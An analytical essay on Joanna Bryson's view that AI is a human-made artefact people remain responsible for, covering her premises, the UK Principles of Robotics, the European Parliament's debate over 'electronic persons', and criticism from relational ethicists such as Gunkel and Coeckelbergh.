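# Joanna Bryson's view of AI as a human-made artefact: its influence and its critics

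## What Bryson argues, premise by premise

Joanna Bryson is a computer scientist and, since 2020, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. She argues that artificial intelligence is something people make, that people therefore remain responsible for what it does, and that nobody should build an AI system to which people would owe moral duties. Her view is part of a long debate over whether a machine could ever be responsible for its own actions, and whether anyone could ever wrong a machine. Bryson treats these mainly as questions about what people should build and what laws they should write, while many philosophers treat them as questions about what machines are or will be like.

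Bryson's interest in the subject goes back to the mid-1990s, when she was part of a team building a humanoid robot. Bryson (2010) recalls in *Robots Should Be Slaves* that well-educated colleagues kept telling her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug the robot, even though it did not work at all at the time. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, the abstract of a conference keynote, Bryson (2026) traces her first ethics paper, published in 1998, to this kind of confusion. She and Philip Kime rewrote that paper in 2010 and published the new version in 2011 as *Just an artifact*. They argued that both the fear of robot conquest and the hope that AI will carry on human culture for ever come from a confusion about where ethics comes from. They accepted that AI brings threats and promises, but argued that these are of the same kind as those of factories and advertising.

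### Her terms

The fullest statement of the argument is a 2018 article, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, which Bryson still cited in the 2026 abstract for her account of moral agency. She defines its key terms more narrowly than usual and says the definitions apply only to that article. An **agent** is anything that brings about change, as a chemical agent does. A **moral agent** is something that a society holds responsible for its actions. A **moral patient** is something whose well-being a society holds itself responsible for preserving. A **moral subject** is anything that is a moral agent, a moral patient or both. An **artefact** is an object that moral agents deliberately create.

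She also defines intelligence and consciousness without the moral weight those words normally carry. A system is intelligent, in her sense, if it can detect when one of its available actions is appropriate, and conscious if it can act on memories of individual events. Many machines meet the first definition and some may well meet the second, but on her definitions this implies nothing about what anyone owes them.

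Bryson defines both moral agents and moral patients by what a society does, without reference to what the thing itself is like. On a property-based view, moral status depends on features such as the capacity to suffer, so a society can fail to recognise a moral patient. Bryson's definition rules this out, and so assumes part of her conclusion. She also doesn't keep strictly to it. She warns against making robots that *deserve* to be moral patients, and it is hard to see what "deserve" could mean if a society's decision settled the matter. Perhaps the most charitable reading is that people already accept norms protecting creatures that suffer, so a suffering robot would have a claim under those norms.

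### The argument in steps

Bryson does not number her premises, and she spreads them over several publications. Put in order, they run roughly as follows.

1. Ethics is the whole set of behaviour that maintains a society, including the behaviour that sets it apart from other societies.
2. People make both ethical systems and AI.
3. The moral place of AI is therefore something people choose, and not something they discover.
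4. Whoever deliberately makes a thing takes on responsibility for it.
5. People will own whatever they manufacture, and it is wrong to own a moral subject.
6. People therefore have a duty not to build AI to which they would owe duties.

Her own wording of the conclusion is "We are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to."

Bryson regards her definition of ethics as her most radical departure from convention. Almost any system of behaviour that keeps a society going will include a ban on murder, but it will also include customs that do little except give a group its identity. She therefore has no single standard for calling one society more ethical than another. She can compare them only on a named measure, as when she writes that the end of slavery made societies more egalitarian and their laws more coherent. She accepts that the Nazis had an elaborate system of ethics, a conclusion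 many readers will reject. But the later steps of her argument don't require all of this. Someone who believes in objective moral truth can agree that parliaments write the law on robots and that engineers decide what robots are like, but will resist the further claim that AI's moral place is *entirely* a matter of choice.

As evidence that societies construct their ethics, Bryson points out that some already protect flags and holy books, and that societies differ in the age at which they begin to hold a child responsible. The other half of the premise is that people make AI. In *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter for lawyers, Bryson (2020) argues that this also holds for machine learning, which might seem an exception because a program finds regularities in data and nobody writes its rules by hand. She says such a system is still designed,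 even if part of the design is automated, because people choose the algorithm and the training data and decide when the system is ready for release.

If Bryson is right, people must choose both what status to give intelligent artefacts and what sort of artefact to build. This is the most distinctive part of her position. Other writers ask what people would owe a robot that could suffer. Bryson thinks designers can leave suffering out, so she asks why anyone would make such a robot.

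Bryson's premise about responsibility has a similar basis. In the 2020 chapter, she writes that "artificial" means that something came about through a human process, so humans are responsible for it by default, and that no fact of biology or computer science marks a point at which that responsibility must end. Having a child is different, she argues, because parents cannot choose the dispositions that children share with other primates.

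In the 2018 article, Bryson responds to the possibility that a machine might surprise its makers with what she admits is a trick question: would it be moral to build a machine that, of its own volition, chose anything but the most moral action? It makes sense to speak of the machine's own volition only if its makers have left its decisions so obscure that they cannot predict them, and deliberately blinding oneself to an outcome is ordinarily negligence, not an excuse. This reply works only if makers can avoid the obscurity. Bryson thinks they can, because they can test how a learned system behaves without understanding every internal component.

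Bryson states the ownership premise most plainly on her blog. In March 2016 she added a note to *clones should not be slaves* (Bryson, 2015), a post about fictional androids. She agreed with a critic that nobody should own moral subjects, but called it a "political and economic reality" that people will own what they manufacture. She concluded that they should not manufacture moral subjects. She made an exception of the androids in *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner*, which she regards as modified clones. In her view, such beings would inherit apes' trouble with subordination, and owning them would permanently damage them.

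This seems to me the weakest premise if it must support the conclusion alone, because a legislature could ban people from owning a machine that was a moral subject.

In the 2018 article, Bryson also argues that it would be wrong to put artefacts in competition with people, to make them suffer or to make them needlessly mortal. People would be harmed too, since a company or a government could blame its own decisions on the machine. She then considers who would benefit. A machine that is never built loses nothing, unless unbuilt machines have rights. The only argument she finds persuasive for a benefit to people is that treating a very complex and opaque system as a moral agent might some day be the simplest way to control it. Nobody has yet shown this, and she would not give up human responsibility on the basis of speculation.

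Bryson sets two criteria for any recommendation of this kind. The resulting moral system should be coherent, which includes not demanding the impossible, and it should disturb existing norms as little as possible. She models the second criterion on common law and concedes that it is the less definitive of the two, but it is why she would rather change the design of a machine than rewrite the law around it.

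Bryson carefully distinguishes description from recommendation. She presents two claims as description, based on her stipulated meaning of "ethics": that people make ethical systems and AI, and that giving AI moral standing is an avoidable choice. Her claim that people ought to avoid it is normative, and she calls it open to debate. The premises about responsibility and ownership mix the two. Courts hold makers and operators to account, and buyers own products, but it is a value judgement that courts should continue to do so and that no one should ever own a moral subject. A reader can therefore accept her whole description and still want to build artificial persons.

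### Servants you own

*Robots Should Be Slaves* grew out of a 2007 Oxford meeting on artificial companions, and it is more practical than its title suggests. Bryson makes four claims in it:

- Servants are good and useful to have, so long as nobody is dehumanised.
- A robot can be a servant without being a person.
- It is right and natural for people to own robots.
- It would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

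She adds, as a corollary, that it would also be wrong to build robots to which people owed personhood. She explains that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", not people you own. She later dropped the line from her talks because she found that nobody can use the word without invoking the history of human slavery.

Most of the chapter concerns what people lose when they mistake a robot for a companion. People have limited time and attention, so an evening with a machine may leave less of both for family or neighbours. Institutions can also use automation to avoid responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station where the early Sunday train fails to stop, and no one is there to apologise or find the stranded passenger a taxi to the airport.

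Bryson argues that builders therefore have a duty to back up a robot's memory continuously somewhere else and give it a mass-produced body, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. She concludes that people have obligations *regarding* robots, but not really *to* them.

### A robot damages a house

A hypothetical case shows how responsibility would be assigned. A landlord owns a cleaning robot that a tenant operates, and the robot floods the kitchen and ruins the floor.

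Bryson holds that damage by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault. If the tenant sent the robot to mop around an open drain after reading a warning against it, the tenant should pay. If a valve failed because it was poorly made, the fault may lie with the manufacturer, and the tenant can sue. The 2018 article names the owner alongside the operator without saying how to divide the blame. But her comparison with people who must keep control of their dogs and cars suggests that a landlord who knew about the leak and handed the robot over anyway would be negligent.

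If no part had failed and the robot had instead learned to leave the tap running, Bryson would send the investigator to the developer's records of training and testing. Designers still have a duty to watch for effects they did not expect.

The robot may have been able to tell that flooding a kitchen is bad. Bryson accepts that a machine can take a moral action, by which she means that it has more than one option, society regards one of them as better, and the machine can recognise that option and act on it. Small children and pets can do this too, and the law does not hold them responsible either. Giving the robot a bank account to pay for the floor would not help. In the 2020 chapter, Bryson argues that the law exists mainly to deter wrongdoing and only secondarily to compensate for it. Fining the robot would not deter it, and might give the landlord, the tenant and the manufacturer less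 reason to take care.

### From "undesirable" to "impossible"

In 2018 Bryson held that people could build AI systems as moral agents or moral patients, but that neither was desirable. In May 2026 she answered a correspondent who was working on a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, she wrote that "it is impossible to build an artefact that is peer to a human". She described *Robots Should Be Slaves* and *Just an artifact* as early work, and pointed to newer papers that make the case better.

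Most of the reasoning comes from one of those papers, *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025). They argue that holding people responsible depends on their lasting aversion to losing their liberty or standing, which nobody can simply switch off. Engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to penalties, but they can just as easily design it to stop responding, and an operator or intruder can delete the memories on which its caution depends. They suggest that deleting a misbehaving program is no more a punishment than swatting a fly. They add that people can hold one another in check partly because they are roughly equal in power, whereas digital systems can change or multiply almost instantly.

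*Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023) applies a similar thought to the workplace. Collaboration assumes parties of similar status, and talk of AI "co-workers" may blur the line between real peers and false ones.

Being a peer takes more than being called responsible by a society. Under the 2018 definition, a parliament could make a robot a moral agent tomorrow simply by holding it responsible. Bryson does not dispute this in the 2026 letter, but she denies that the robot would then have the same relationship to its fellow citizens as they have to one another. Because a manufacturer could mass-produce such "persons", she expects that any responsibility given to them would only become a means of power for capital. An early form of this argument appears in the 2018 article, where she remarks that jailing or bankrupting a purely synthetic entity would dissuade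 no one.

Bryson seems not to have changed her view on moral patients. In her slides for *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, from the same month as the letter, she sorts entities by whether they are unique and vulnerable and by whether they can know and carry out the law. Under the title "Robots Are Not Peers", she appears to group "badly designed AI", such as a system with no autosave, with animals as a matter for welfare. So she still thinks a careless engineer could build something with a claim on people's care.

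Bryson's position on moral agents has hardened. In her 2018 article, she allowed that AI might meet contemporary requirements for moral agency and that treating it as an agent could prove useful. Schmitz and Bryson write that nobody can ever *rationally* treat digital systems as legal or moral agents. But "impossible" goes further than their argument does. They call a machine whose motivation nobody could tamper with a very unlikely candidate for a government bureaucracy. That is a judgement about the machine's suitability, and it leaves open whether someone could build one.

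The stronger claim also changes what her conclusion forbids. If nobody can build a human peer, a duty not to build one has no practical effect. The duty would then apply only to building artificial moral patients, which are machines that can be wronged but cannot be held responsible for anything.

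## How the view entered robot ethics and European policy

Bryson herself brought her premises about responsibility and ownership into public policy early. In 2010, the year *Robots Should Be Slaves* appeared, she helped write a set of British principles that contain several of them. Her part in later European decisions is much harder to show, because policymakers may have read or consulted her, or may have reached the same conclusion on their own.

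### The UK Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics. The guests came from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Fourteen people wrote the resulting principles, which the EPSRC put online in 2011. Five years later Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) published them formally in *Principles of Robotics*, with only small corrections. They rejected Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws because those laws govern how robots behave, whereas real law has to govern the people who design, sell and use robots. Their own five rules are roughly as follows.

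1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
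4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use a deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, and the robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. It should be possible to find out who has legal responsibility for any robot.

The rule that makes humans the responsible agents most plainly expresses Bryson's premise about responsibility. In their commentary, Boden and colleagues wrote that a robot "is never legally responsible for anything". To make this workable, they suggested a register like the British one for cars, so that someone whose kitchen was flooded by a robot would know where to start looking for the person responsible. The transparency rule matches Bryson's worry that people will mistake robots for companions. The group accepted that a robot toy may comfort someone who cannot keep a pet, as long as the owner can find out what it really is. They worried that a manufacturer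 might claim the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them. The weapons rule depends least on her position, since someone who expected robots to become persons could also accept it.

Bryson's conclusion that nobody should build AI to which people would owe duties is not among the five EPSRC principles. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, is inconsistent about this. In the essay, she derives the duty not to build such AI from the fact that people own robots, then says that the principles do not go that far, which matches their published text. But in a reply to a reader below the essay, she calls this duty "the entire point of the Principles".

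Bryson recalls that nobody had asked for a document. The funders seem to have wanted only a discussion, but the academics wanted something to show for their time, so everyone spent much of the last day drafting. Officials feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and they hoped to turn press attention towards safety. By her account, it was the participants who insisted on denying robots legal responsibility and on protecting users from deception. She reports "striking unanimity" among the academics that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma. The group compromised on weapons. Most of those present had pacifist leanings, but armies already used robots, and the group came to think that the document would lose its influence if it opened with a principle everyone knew to be false.

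This is good evidence that Bryson was one of the text's authors. SCAI's *Joanna J. Bryson* (2023), a biography for a conference in Singapore, calls her a key author. She says she knows of no author who is entirely happy with the text, but that they respect it because they agreed on it democratically. If the academics were as unanimous as she remembers, some of them probably held the view before they met her.

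Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, raised a difficulty for the rule on responsibility. A robot's safety depends on its task, and its exact task may be hard to identify when it works within a complex system of people and machines. Suppose that a care robot monitors a patient day and night and fails to report a fall. The firm that made the sensor, the developer who trained the software, the hospital that cut its night staff and the nurse who relied on the alerts may all have contributed. A court that accepts that humans are responsible must still decide which ones, and in what proportion. Boden and colleagues partly foresaw this. They accepted that designers and users may share fault, and offered the register only as a starting point. Boddington's point gives no reason to blame the robot, but it does mean that the principle leaves most of the hard questions to be settled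 by liability law.

### Did the principles spread?

Boden and colleagues report that British Standard BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, incorporates the principles, and that an influential 2015 paper on AI research priorities cites them. Bryson adds that the standard lists deception and anthropomorphism as hazards.

In a note of March 2023, she makes the much larger claim that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted "these same five principles" in 2019, in a slightly different order and with improvements such as a mention of sustainability. The OECD's five principles concern inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. Four of them have counterparts in the British rules on rights, transparency, safety and legal responsibility. The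 British rule on weapons has no OECD counterpart, and Bryson concedes that the OECD put human well-being in its place. She thinks the British text had already implied the principle of well-being.

The OECD's five principles leave out what is distinctive in the British text, which weakens the match between them. The OECD asks the organisations and individuals who operate AI to answer for its proper functioning, but it does not state in the principles that AI is a manufactured artefact or that a machine cannot be a responsible agent. Safety, transparency and accountability appear in codes for many technologies. Evidence that the OECD drew on the British text would be a citation or a statement from someone who drafted the principles. Bryson's note contains neither, so for now the overlap can be treated only as agreement.

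### The European Parliament's "electronic persons"

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, as people and companies do. In February 2017 the European Parliament raised the possibility of giving it to robots. Its members worried that a machine that learns from its own experience might cause harm nobody could have foreseen, and that the victim might then find that no one had to pay compensation.

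In paragraph 59 of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study several remedies for damage caused by robots. Most were financial, such as compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for manufacturers or owners who paid into a fund. Paragraph 59(f) added a specific legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated robots would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. The resolution changed no law, and in paragraph 56 Parliament stated that, at least for now, a human must be responsible.

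Members of the European Parliament wrote in the annex to their resolution that a code of conduct for robotics research "should consider humans, not robots, as the responsible agents". This is almost the wording of the UK principle that Bryson helped to write. Someone may well have copied it into the resolution, which she was soon to attack, but members gave no source for the phrase, so the similarity is only suggestive.

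A better documented source of opposition inside the Parliament is a study that its Legal Affairs Committee commissioned from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) argued that a company can act in law only because human beings stand behind it. If a human also stands behind the robot, she reasoned, making it an electronic person serves no purpose, and if no human does, the law would be treating a machine without will or feeling as an actor. She thought insurance and a compensation fund would serve victims better.

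The May 2016 draft that Nevejans criticised went further than the final resolution. It would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and reduced other people's responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. The final text dropped the rights, and under it greater autonomy increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot. There is no proof that Nevejans caused these changes, but she had advised the committee, and her reference list includes neither Bryson nor the UK principles. The case against electronic persons had therefore reached the Parliament before Bryson published her own legal version of it.

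Bryson was a public critic by March 2017, when IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* reported her warning that a draft containing the word "person" is probably in trouble. The magazine also describes her as a working member of Ethically Aligned Design, a project of the engineers' association IEEE. This advisory role does not connect her to the Parliament's text.

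### The argument of "Of, For, and By the People"

Later in 2017 Bryson published *Of, For, and By the People* with two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They accept that a legislature could already make a robot a legal person. Legal personality is a fiction that lawmakers grant when it suits their purposes, and some countries have granted it to rivers and idols. It is also divisible, since a legal person may have some rights and duties and lack others. They ask whether electronic persons would serve the purposes of the law, which they take to be furthering the interests of the legal persons it recognises and enforcing weighty moral rights. When equally weighty moral rights conflict, they hold that those of humans should prevail.

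Bryson, Diamantis and Grant mainly fear that if robots were legal persons, people would use them as a liability shield. Their example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors turned to the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the creditors' contracts were with the Council alone. A delivery company might do something similar by making each of its drones an electronic person with a small fund. A pedestrian injured by a drone could collect everything in its fund and still have no claim against the company.

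Courts can sometimes look behind a legal person to the people who control it, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The three authors reply that courts do this rarely and unpredictably, and that an advanced robot might have no one behind it, because it could operate without human direction after its release. A legislature could require the makers to give the robot money, but that money could just as easily leave the robot's account. A court could then neither jail the robot nor obtain a meaningful apology from it.

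This is a strong argument against paragraph 59(f) as the Parliament worded it, with no rule on capital or on who is responsible for the robot, but a weaker one against every possible form of electronic personality. The three authors accept that "very careful planning" might yield ways to hold robots to account.

Writing alone, Bryson has been less cautious. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, Bryson (2018) told a correspondent that the point of the article was that there is no way to do so. Her reason, which she later developed with Schmitz, was that no programmer can give a machine a person's lasting aversion to punishment. Even companies answer to the law only to the extent that the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong. She would therefore punish whoever chose to let the system operate autonomously. She would also require developers to document how they built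 and trained it, and to keep secure logs of what it perceived and decided, so that courts have evidence.

In the same post she wrote that her co-authors had "way more influence on the paper than I did", although the article lists their contributions as equal. Either way, its legal reasoning is not hers alone.

### The open letter and the refusal of 2020

In spring 2018, while the Commission was preparing its strategy on AI, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic persons. Nevejans states that she wrote it, and a participant in a Utrecht University seminar who decided to sign it confirms this in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates the letter to 5 April. By 8 June it had 257 signatures.

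Euronews (2018) quotes the signatories as calling the status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots can do. Their legal argument closely follows Nevejans's study. In passages that Gizmodo Australia reproduced, they argued that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, which would conflict with those of humans, and that it could not have the status of a company because no humans would direct it. James Hughes, a sociologist who expects some future robots to deserve rights, told Gizmodo Australia that the human rights argument was circular.

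Press accounts name the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila among the signatories but not Bryson, so her signature is unconfirmed. Even if she signed, the letter was written by a lawyer who had made the same case in 2016 without citing her.

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had drafted the Parliament's report, thought the experts had read only part of it. Hansens reports in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she replied that members had asked the Commission to study the option and had not called for the status. She preferred to place liability on whoever was best able to prevent the risk. She had a point about the text, but by including the option the Parliament gave it a standing that academic proposals never had.

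In October 2020 the European Parliament rejected legal personality for AI. It set out its approach to AI in three resolutions, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, members reasoned that legal personality was unnecessary because harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. This is very close to Bryson's view. In the intellectual property resolution, however, they objected that legal personality for AI would weaken the incentives of human creators, which is not part of her argument. The similarity on liability shows agreement but does not establish her influence, since Nevejans's advice to the Legal Affairs Committee is at least as plausible a source.

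### The case for legal personality

Some critics within European law disagreed with the 2020 refusal. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued that legal personality would make liability stronger. Someone harmed by an AI system may face a developer, a deployer and a user in different countries, bound by complicated contracts, and may need expensive experts to discover who was at fault. An AI system with legal personality would give that person one identifiable, local opponent. They answered the remark that AI lacks human conscience by saying that companies lack it too. They also argued that the new status would be flexible, since its meaning could be defined separately in tax, employment and criminal law.

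Papakonstantinou and de Hert's strongest point is that a rule that "humans are responsible" does little for a victim if finding the human costs more than the damage. But a legislature can solve this without creating a new kind of person, by letting the victim sue the operator and leaving the operator to recover the money from others. They also assume that humans would run the AI much as they now run companies. This answers the worry that no human would be behind the robot, but not Nevejans's other question of what the electronic person would then add. They concede that people might use the status to escape liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and suggest withholding it in such cases, which are the ones where victims would need protection most.

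Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have made a more radical proposal, the "Algorithmic Corporation". AI agents would run this legal entity, which could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. It could help with a practical problem the 2017 debate overlooked, which is that software can be copied or deleted in moments, so a victim may be unable to tell which system did the harm. A registered entity with assets would still be there to sue. Whether it would fail its creditors as the Tin Council did depends on how much capital the law required it to hold and who had to pay when that ran out.

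### The law in late 2026

European law has so far taken the other course. The AI Act of 2024 places its duties on providers, deployers, importers and distributors, all of them people, companies or public bodies. The Product Liability Directive of the same year counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI bring claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Part of the difficulty that Papakonstantinou and de Hert described therefore remains.

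Neither law creates an electronic person, and both fit the British principle that robots are products. They also continue a long European tradition of product regulation, which would probably have produced much the same laws even if Bryson had never written on the subject.

Campaigners in 2026 have called for "No AI Personhood", and Catholic World News reported in October that Pope Leo XIV had told AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI risk obscuring human responsibility. Both agree with Bryson's conclusion, but here too, agreement would be evidence of her influence only if they had cited or consulted her.

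Bryson's recent policy work focuses more on how governments use AI than on personhood. Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for bringing AI into public administration. Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to human beings. Officials who work with a system must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly. An agency should introduce AI only where doing so does not weaken its legitimacy or its stewardship of what the public has entrusted to it. The second condition would rule out much existing practice. For example, a benefits officer who sees only a risk score and cannot check how the system reached it cannot really answer for the decision they sign.

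## Relational ethicists and the word "slave"

While the European debate was mostly about who should pay when a machine does damage, relational ethicists ask how people should treat the machine. They hold that a being's moral status depends more on how people encounter and treat it than on its inner properties. The best known of them are Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, and David Gunkel, who teaches communication at Northern Illinois University. Gunkel has been one of Bryson's most persistent critics and also a colleague. He edited the proceedings of a symposium on the moral status of machines with her and Torrance.

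### Moral status as it appears in a relationship

Coeckelbergh made his case in 2010 by pointing out problems with the property-based view. No robot of the time was conscious or able to suffer, so the view offered little guidance about the machines people already lived with. Philosophers also disagree about which property matters, and nobody can prove that a particular machine has it. Infants lack some of the properties philosophers favour, such as rationality, yet few people think they count for less.

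Under the heading *Towards a social-relational approach*, Coeckelbergh drops the requirement that people know for certain what a robot is really like. Its features still matter, but only as people experience them within a particular relationship and the society around it. He also treats moral consideration as a matter of degree, with rights as an especially strong form, so a robot might deserve some consideration without having rights. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), he went on to examine what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all.

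Bryson is closer to the relational view than the title of her most famous paper, *Robots Should Be Slaves*, suggests. She doesn't hold the property-based view either, and in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* she too makes moral status depend on what societies do. She and Coeckelbergh disagree about how much weight to give people's experience of a machine.

In notes for a 2019 workshop at Tilburg University, Bryson called empathy a terrible source of ethical intuitions because it favours whoever most resembles oneself. People want powerful allies and successful children, so they readily see both in machines, and marketers exploit this. This is a serious problem for the relational view, because a company that designs a robot's voice and face largely controls how the robot appears to its owner, and could in effect create its moral status. Coeckelbergh could reply that the wider society's view of the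 robot also counts, and that a society aware of the sales technique might discount the appearance. But that society would then be relying on knowledge of how the machine really works, which his approach was meant to do without.

### Gunkel's four positions

Gunkel begins with David Hume's warning that writers slip from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. He therefore separates the question of whether robots *can* have rights, which concerns what they are, from the question of whether they *should*, which concerns how to treat them. In *The Other Question*, a set of lecture slides, Gunkel (2019) combines the possible answers into four positions.

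- Robots cannot have rights and should not have them. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, holds that computer systems will remain products of human decisions however independently they behave. Gunkel objects that studies of people interacting with robots tell against this, because people become fond of machines they know to be machines.
- Robots can have rights, or soon will be able to, and should have them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects machines to equal and probably surpass human intelligence, which would make their moral standing an important issue. Gunkel objects that this only postpones the decision, and that it derives an "ought" from an "is".
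- Robots can have rights but should not have them. This is where he places Bryson.
- Robots cannot have rights but should have them. Kate Darling, who works on law and robotics, wrote in 2012 that robots were nowhere near as complex as animals, yet people reacted to some of them much as they react to animals. Gunkel worries that this makes morality depend on personal feeling.

He gives Bryson this label because she wrote in 2016 that society could make robots moral agents or patients, but that being possible did not make it desirable. The label fits less well now that her view of moral agency has hardened and moved closer to Johnson's, but it still seems to fit her view of moral patients.

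Gunkel finds significant problems in all four positions and proposes to reverse the order of the questions. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics begins when one meets another who does not fit one's own ideas. On Gunkel's account, people first find that they have to respond, and only then work out who or what they have responded to. The rights that might follow need not be extensive. In the Sentience Institute interview *David Gunkel on robot rights* (2022), he says that robots might share some powers or immunities with people, but that the whole set would probably be very different. It is less clear how to tell from his approach which response is right, since switching a robot off is also a response.

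### Does she assume that robots are instruments?

Gunkel notes that Bryson's position reaffirms the instrumental theory of technology, which treats machines as means to human ends. If she assumed that theory without defending it, her argument would be circular, because relational ethicists deny that every robot is only a means.

This objection fits Bryson's early work better than her later work. In the abstract of her 2010 chapter, she stated as fact that robots are "fully owned by us" and that people determine their goals. The abstract gives no argument against the suspicion that owning some robots might be wrong. By 2018 she was arguing that people could make something more than an instrument and had good reasons not to. To answer that, a critic has to show that making such a machine would be worthwhile, or that makers cannot avoid it. The studies of people's fondness for robots do neither.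 They show how people do treat robots, and Hume's warning applies to them as much as to claims about circuits. The objection still applies to her premise about ownership, which a law could overturn.

Gunkel also accuses Bryson of asceticism. He compares her advice that people should not create robot companions, or treat a robot as they would treat themselves, to abstinence-only education. The complaint has some practical force, because a company that refuses to make companions leaves the market to one that is willing. But that is a reason to regulate both companies, and it doesn't show that making companions is right.

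### Between person and thing

In his 2023 book *Person, Thing, Robot*, Gunkel argues that law and moral philosophy sort everything into persons and things, and that robots fit neither category. The chapter "Why Robots Should Not Be Slaves" examines slavery as a proposed solution. Romans regarded a slave as more than a thing but less than a full person, and several modern writers have proposed a similar status for robots. Gunkel calls this "Slavery 2.0" and thinks it creates worse problems than it solves. Smith (2023), in a review with the same title as the book, quotes his warning that imposing this framework on other cultures "risks reproducing the injustices and injuries of colonialism".

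Bryson's proposal differs from Roman slavery, although her title suggests the comparison. A Roman slave could run a business with a fund set aside by the master, and creditors could often recover no more from the master than the fund was worth. Bryson wants no such arrangement for robots, and it closely resembles the liability shield that she, Diamantis and Grant warned against. She treats robots wholly as things, so Gunkel's objections to a status between person and thing mostly don't apply to her proposal.

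His broader complaint, that two categories are too few, does apply to her. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, makes a similar case against the Principles of Robotics, which Bryson helped to write. He accepts that most robots are little more than tools, but expects new kinds of machine that combine the properties of tools with psychological capacities once found only in complex organisms. He calls robots "liminal", meaning neither living nor simply mechanical. He argues that calling them just tools assumes we already know the limits of what engineers will build.

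The law can accommodate part of this without a third category. It already protects some things much more than others, as with pets and historic buildings, and Bryson's examples of flags and holy books show that people can have strict duties regarding an object without owing it anything. A legislature could therefore regulate a care robot differently from a toaster and still class both as products. But if a robot really had some of the capacities Prescott describes, classing it as a product would not settle whether its owner had wronged it. Bryson would answer that designers should leave those capacities out, but that reply depends on whether they can.

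### What the word "slave" presupposes

Bryson chose her chapter's title because the chapter was for a book about artificial companions, and she thought "companion" was the wrong word for something people buy and sell. She later explained that she had assumed everyone agreed no human could be a slave, so calling robots slaves would make it obvious that they are not human. She dropped the line from her talks once she saw that the word did not have that effect. In 2021 she added that the metaphor might now seem "insane", but that "master" and "slave" had been standard terms in electrical engineering and computing, though engineers had begun to reconsider them.

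The metaphor's problems are logical as well as historical. In *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) quote Bryson's remark that dehumanisation is surely wrong only when its target really is human. They reply that dehumanising a robot is impossible rather than harmless, because it has no humanity to take away. Anyone who calls a robot a slave has therefore already humanised it. They seem to be right, and if so, the word does the opposite of what Bryson intended. Her argument is unaffected, since none of its premises depends on the word, but critics have put much effort into the metaphor that they might have put into the premises.

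Birhane and van Dijk also worry about what treating robots as slaves would do to people. They compare it to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving painful electric shocks to a stranger. The stranger was an actor who came to no harm, but some volunteers were traumatised, and one searched the death notices in case he had killed the man. Similarly, someone who treats a robot as a slave becomes a slave owner in the world as they experience it. This may be bad for the owner, and for a society in which it becomes normal, even though the robot suffers no injustice.

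Bryson's work suggests a remedy: making it so plain that the machine is not human that nobody practises cruelty on something that seems to be a person. The transparency rule in the Principles of Robotics has much the same aim. This remedy will work only if knowing that something is a machine changes how people behave towards it. Prescott points to evidence that people treat robots as more than tools however clear it is that they are machines. By the time of the Tilburg workshop, Bryson shared some of this worry. She had hoped that greater transparency would make human-like machines less hazardous, but now thought that human biology would make people respond to them anyway. If so, labelling a machine as a robot would not be enough, and designers would also have to remove its human-like voice or its claims to have feelings.

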